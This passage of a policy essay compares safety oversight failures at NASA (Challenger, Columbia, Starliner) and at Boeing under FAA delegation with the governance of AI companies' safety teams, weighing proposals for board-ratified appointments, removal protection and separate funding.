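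Safety staff also overlooked evidence they already had. NASA found damage to the O-rings in this type of joint on one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the next sixteen. If the true rate had stayed at one in nine, the chance of damage on so many flights would have been about one in 70,000. Marshall's head of quality assurance said later that, once assembled, the data "just jumps off the page at you", but nobody had assembled it. Marshall's monthly problem reports did not go to the Shuttle's programme managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Most of the paperwork also wrongly listed the joint as having a reliable backup seal, and the error was still there five weeks after the accident.

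### Columbia and safety services for sale

The commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA, independent of the programmes it oversaw. NASA set up a headquarters office in July 1986, but its head lacked that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes for money. In 1990 Congress's auditors called for central funding. In 1999 a review team again concluded that the safety organisation was not independent enough. In 2001 NASA's inspector general, an internal watchdog with a legal mandate, reported that two of the Shuttle's safety officials had nearly identical duties but different managers.

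NASA had still not fixed these problems in January 2003, when a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's wing. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), each programme "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the people they checked. One manager at Johnson Space Center advised the Shuttle programme on safety while also representing the centre and headquarters, and was expected to independently assess his own activities.

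During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The engineers would have had to show that the shuttle was in danger, which they could not do without the pictures. The team running the mission heard a three-minute summary of their 40-minute briefing on the damage. Emails from other worried engineers never reached that team, and the safety staff who attended the meetings were largely silent. The investigators thought the burden should have been to prove that the shuttle was safe, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts places the burden of proof the same way.

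Independence would not have been enough, because the headquarters safety office made a serious mistake of its own. In October 2002, after foam from the same part of the tank had damaged a booster, the office estimated a 99 per cent chance that foam would not come off there again. It left out several known losses and counted both sides of the tank, although only the left side had ever shed foam. Foam had come off the left side on about 10 per cent of the flights with usable images.

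### The authority NASA built

The Columbia investigators wanted an independent technical authority that would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Only this authority could waive a standard. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted one of the investigators, Stephen Turcotte, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

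Waivers had become routine in the Shuttle programme. It listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. An AI company could accumulate exceptions to its safety framework in the same way, even if each one was reasonable when it was approved.

NASA first gave the new authority to named experts, who drew on a headquarters fund and did not report to programme managers. About a year later, a new head of NASA moved the authority into the existing engineering departments. NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health, which its *Technical Authority FAQs* describes as carrying out the Columbia recommendation. They approve changes and waivers to the requirements they are responsible for, according to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*,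 but the programme manager remains responsible for safety. NASA's *Safety, Security, and Mission Services*, part of its budget request for 2021, gives the technical authority its own budget programme. NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018) records a decision to leave the structure unchanged.

This meets most of the recommendation, although all the authority still comes from the administrator, who is also responsible for schedules and costs. The arrangement did not prevent another serious failure in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule first carried astronauts to the International Space Station. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached, and for a time it could not be fully controlled. NASA later made the cautious choice to bring the capsule home empty, and the two astronauts spent more than eight months in orbit.

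Investigators attributed the failure partly to NASA's hands-off contract, which gave the agency little insight into Starliner's development, and to a programme culture that put the supplier's success ahead of technical rigour, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). They also blamed Boeing's poor systems engineering and weak supervision of subcontractors. NASA admitted that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. Managed competition has this drawback because a customer that needs both rivals to survive has a reason to overlook the weaker one's faults.

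### Boeing employees who approve Boeing's designs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, lacks the staff to check every part of a new airliner. It therefore lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve designs and finished aircraft on its behalf. Before 2009, the FAA appointed these employees at Boeing directly, and they reported to FAA engineers. Boeing then took over selecting and managing them in its own unit, which the FAA oversees as a whole. Members of the unit have a duty to the FAA, but Boeing sets their pay and decides their promotions.

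The transportation committee of the House of Representatives investigated the 737 MAX crashes and published its final report in September 2020. Boeing had been in a hurry to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down anything new. One new feature was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test and didn't tell the agency.

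In a 2016 internal survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Managers outside the unit also met resistance when they objected. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged Boeing to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Pierson, a former naval officer, told Congress that when he said the Navy had stopped work over lesser concerns, the head of the 737 programme replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Investigators did not blame factory errors for either crash, so his account is evidence only of how Boeing treated a warning.

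Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA has to approve new members of the unit, and supervisors who interfere with their work can face civil penalties. The same law set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024, a few weeks after a section of fuselage blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the unit to protect its members, and the panel agreed that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking used to decide whom to lay off first.

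The pressure on the unit continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA said that in one case a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the member had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The proposed fines were very small compared with the price of a single airliner. But the law gave the FAA a specific offence to investigate, which nobody has when a product manager at an AI company presses its safety team.

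The FAA has meanwhile returned some responsibility to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed the unit's authority for three years, and in September it let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft. FAA inspectors and Boeing staff were to issue them in alternate weeks. This rotation resembles the one used for state-chartered banks, and lets the FAA check whether Boeing's staff are more lenient than its own.

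### What public ownership changes

NASA had no shareholders, yet it developed much the same faults as Boeing. Both were under pressure to keep to a schedule, NASA because of its plans for the space station and Boeing because of its customers and competition from Airbus. In both, the people whose work was being checked controlled the pay or budgets of those checking it, and engineers' warnings weakened or disappeared on the way to senior managers. Removing the profit motive from an AI company would therefore not be enough to make its safety team effective. Public agencies and private firms still face different legal and commercial conditions, which affect who can find out about a mistake and act on it.

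| | NASA | Boeing | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Missions set by government | Profit | Profit, sometimes with a public mission in the charter |
| Who can dismiss safety staff | Managers, within civil service rules | Managers; penalties for interfering with those who act for the FAA | Managers; California protects some who report dangers |
| Source of money | Congress | Sales and investors | Sales and investors |
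| Public access to records | A legal right to request them, with exceptions | What it publishes or others obtain | Frameworks and model reports; little else |
| Inspector general | Yes | No, but one reviews the FAA's work | No |
| Courts | The law shields many policy decisions | Victims, investors and prosecutors can sue | The same, but largely untested |
| Legislature | Sets the budget and holds hearings | Holds hearings and changes the law | Holds hearings and changes the law |
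| Rivals in the market | None in the US during the Shuttle years | Mainly Airbus | Several |
| Chance for staff to join a rival | Limited | Limited | High |

These differences are real, but few studies show how they affect behaviour. George Boyne's *Public and Private Management: What's the Difference?* (2002) reviewed 34 empirical studies of 13 common beliefs about public organisations. Most of the evidence supported only three: that public organisations are more bureaucratic, that their managers care less about money, and that their managers feel less committed to their organisation. The studies did not generally support the belief that public managers have vaguer goals or a stronger wish to serve the public. Many also did not control for other differences, such as an organisation's size or the work it does.

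Managers who care less about money should be less tempted by a launch bonus, which is some reason to expect better safety decisions at a public agency. But David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) found that publicly owned facilities in the United States broke clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalise them. A public body pays fines out of public money, and its managers can appeal to politicians. Safety laws may therefore be easier to enforce against an AI company than against a government laboratory.

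Differences between public bodies can be just as large. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board contrasted NASA with the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had run reactors for 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That record makes a true rate above about one accident in 1,800 reactor-years very unlikely, whereas NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. The Navy's experts on technical standards were separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. When nobody disagreed with a proposal, leaders were expected to look for objections themselves. The programme's director served for at least eight years. Both the reactors and the shuttles were publicly owned, so ownership doesn't explain the gap in safety. Organisation can explain at most part of it, because reactors and shuttles are very different machines.

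Congress and NASA's inspector general give outsiders information about the agency that they don't get about a private firm. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, reports to both Congress and NASA's administrator. In February 2026 the panel publicly called the plan for Artemis III, a mission to land astronauts on the Moon, high risk, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*. Every year the inspector general publishes a report on the agency's main problems, most recently NASA OIG's *2026 Report on NASA’s Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026).

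Such warnings have a mixed record. The inspector general's criticism in 2001 changed little before the Columbia accident, and in 1996 the advisory panel concluded that giving a contractor more of the Shuttle's work created no unacceptable risk. Legislators can also contribute to the problems they investigate. The House Committee on Science held a hearing on the Columbia report within two weeks of its publication (*The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, 2003), but Congress also approves NASA's budget, and the Shuttle's budget and workforce had fallen by 40 per cent in the 1990s.

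Public ownership made its clearest difference after the Starliner flight. An independent team examined the decisions of NASA's leaders as well as the broken thrusters, and NASA published the team's 311-page report in February 2026. The administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds" and promised to hold leaders accountable, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). By contrast, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not examine the human decisions at OpenAI. NASA's report, however, came out 20 months after the launch, and The Space Review found many technical details blacked out, some at Boeing's direction.

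Private firms are more exposed to the courts than public agencies are. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. The same year, a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety. Before the crashes, the board had no committee responsible for safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. Many AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are also incorporated in Delaware, so their directors have a personal reason to ask for regular reports from the safety team, but less reason to check that the reports are accurate.

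The last two rows of the table matter most for AI companies. A rival's launch creates more urgent pressure than NASA usually faced, but rivals also offer safety researchers another job if their company overrules their objections. Researchers can also start their own company, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. Being able to leave helps the researchers more than the public, because the companies that most need critics may lose them first.

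### Protecting a safety team like an independent agency

Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, proposed in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024) that AI companies borrow protections from public bodies. He points out that OpenAI's chief executive controls who sits on its Safety Advisory Group, while the board relies on that group for information to check the chief executive. His model is the independent agency, such as the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can dismiss them only for cause. The bank funds itself with interest from the securities it owns, so it doesn't need Congress to approve its budget.

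Caputo suggests three similar protections for an AI safety team. The board would have to ratify appointments to the team, the company could not freely remove its members, and a separate fund would pay for its work even if the company stopped growing.

Ratification would let the board block a chief executive's choice of an inexperienced or compliant candidate. Boeing's history offers some support for this, since Congress restored the FAA's say over who acts on its behalf after the company's own choices proved unreliable. But a board can ratify only the people it is offered, and part-time directors may not recognise a weak candidate. They could ask an outside expert to interview the finalists. Appointments would also need to last long enough for members to learn the job. The chair of OpenAI's group serves for one year, while the head of the Navy's reactor programme serves for at least eight.

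Protection from removal addresses a real fear, as the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers in October 2026 showed, but it would not be enough on its own. NASA's safety staff were silent in 2003 without anyone having to dismiss them. At Boeing, the 2024 panel worried about pay and layoff rankings. A company can also dissolve a team while keeping every member employed, as OpenAI did when it spread the work of its Preparedness team over several departments. The protection would therefore also have to cover pay, rank, reassignment and access to models, and require the board's approval before anyone dissolves the team.

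Separate funding has the strongest case of the three protections. Investigators of both shuttle accidents objected to safety staff who depended on the programmes they checked, and Congress's auditors reported in 1990 that most NASA safety managers believed central funding would ensure their independence. The main difficulty is setting the amount, because monitoring needs more computing power as the work it covers expands. A fixed sum would soon be too small for a growing company, but a guaranteed share of the company's computing power and research budget would grow with it. If the company shrank, the safety team would have fewer resources but also less work to check.

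None of these protections gives the team any power over a release. A secure, well-funded group could advise against a launch and be overruled. The Columbia investigators went further and recommended that only the technical authority be able to waive a standard. An AI company could let managers decide whether to release a model that meets its safety framework, but require the safety team's consent for any exception. Managers who disagreed could appeal to the board, and both sides would have to put their reasons in writing.

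### Three objections

The most obvious drawback is delay. Caputo accepts that protected teams would create friction and take resources from useful work. Delay matters more at a company that releases a major model every few months than at an agency that plans a flight for years. A deadline would limit it. If the team had not decided within, say, ten working days, the board would take over the decision. The company should not treat a missed deadline as approval, since that would reward managers for sending the evidence late.

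A protected team could also become careless or obstructive, with nobody able to correct it. In Caputo's plan, the board would keep checking that the team did its job well, so the team would be independent of managers but accountable to directors. The 99 per cent estimate at NASA shows why this check is necessary. The board could have internal auditors examine the team's reasoning and could test the team with planted faults. It should be able to dismiss members for poor work, but not for a well-reasoned objection that later proved unnecessary.

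The most damaging objection is that someone can replace the board itself. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Within days he was back and most of the directors were gone. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not keep the company together after doing so.

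NASA's administrator could not have taken the workforce to a competitor in this way. At AI companies, employees who own valuable shares and can easily find another job have an informal veto over their board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, is less exposed to this pressure, but it can't run the company without the staff either. Caputo cites the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's doubt that such structures will restrain the profit motive, and concludes that outside regulation would still be necessary.

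Even a post protected by law may not be secure. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, another of Caputo's models, without citing any of the causes listed in the statute. Caputo had already noted that American courts were turning against independent agencies. That trend rests on the president's constitutional powers, so it doesn't stop a private company from limiting its own chief executive's powers.

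### What a charter can do and what needs a law

A company can adopt many of these controls right away, but how long they last depends on where it writes them down. Managers can usually change an internal policy with the board's approval, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy. A Delaware company also needs its shareholders' consent to change its charter. A contract with an outsider is harder still to abandon, because the outsider can sue.

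| Control | What a company can do by policy, contract or charter | What a law can add |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Require the board to ratify the team's leaders | Let a regulator reject unsuitable people |
| Dismissal | Require cause and promise compensation | Order reinstatement; penalise managers who interfere |
| Money | Reserve a share of budget and computing power | Set a minimum for every company |
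| Exceptions to safety rules | Require the team's consent | Make an unauthorised exception an offence |
| Records | Let outside evaluators publish what they find | Give investigators the power to demand documents |
| Investigation of failures | Hire independent investigators | Start an inquiry the company does not want |

Contracts are least effective at keeping someone in a job. Courts rarely force an employer to take back a person it dismissed in breach of contract, and usually award money instead. If OpenAI had promised its head of Preparedness two years' salary if dismissed, the dismissal would have cost about $1.1 million at the pay it advertised in 2025, which the company could easily afford. The promise would give an employee who feared dismissal some security, but the safety team would still lose a critic if the company chose to pay.

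Contracts also bind only the company that signs them, and a careful company may fear that its rivals will move faster. A law can impose the same delay on every company. An agreement with a public authority is a middle option. OpenAI, for example, made concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that it can't cancel merely by replacing its directors.

A company cannot create its own inspector general, because the office's value comes from powers that the organisation under inspection didn't grant and can't take away. Those powers achieve little if the staff who know what happened won't talk. In 2026 Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the US agency that investigates transport accidents, told senators that many employees of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had been afraid to speak to her investigators about a fatal mid-air collision near Washington. AVweb's *Senate Panel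 Advances FAA Safety Review* (2026) describes the hearing, which concerned a bill to have outside experts review how the FAA manages safety.
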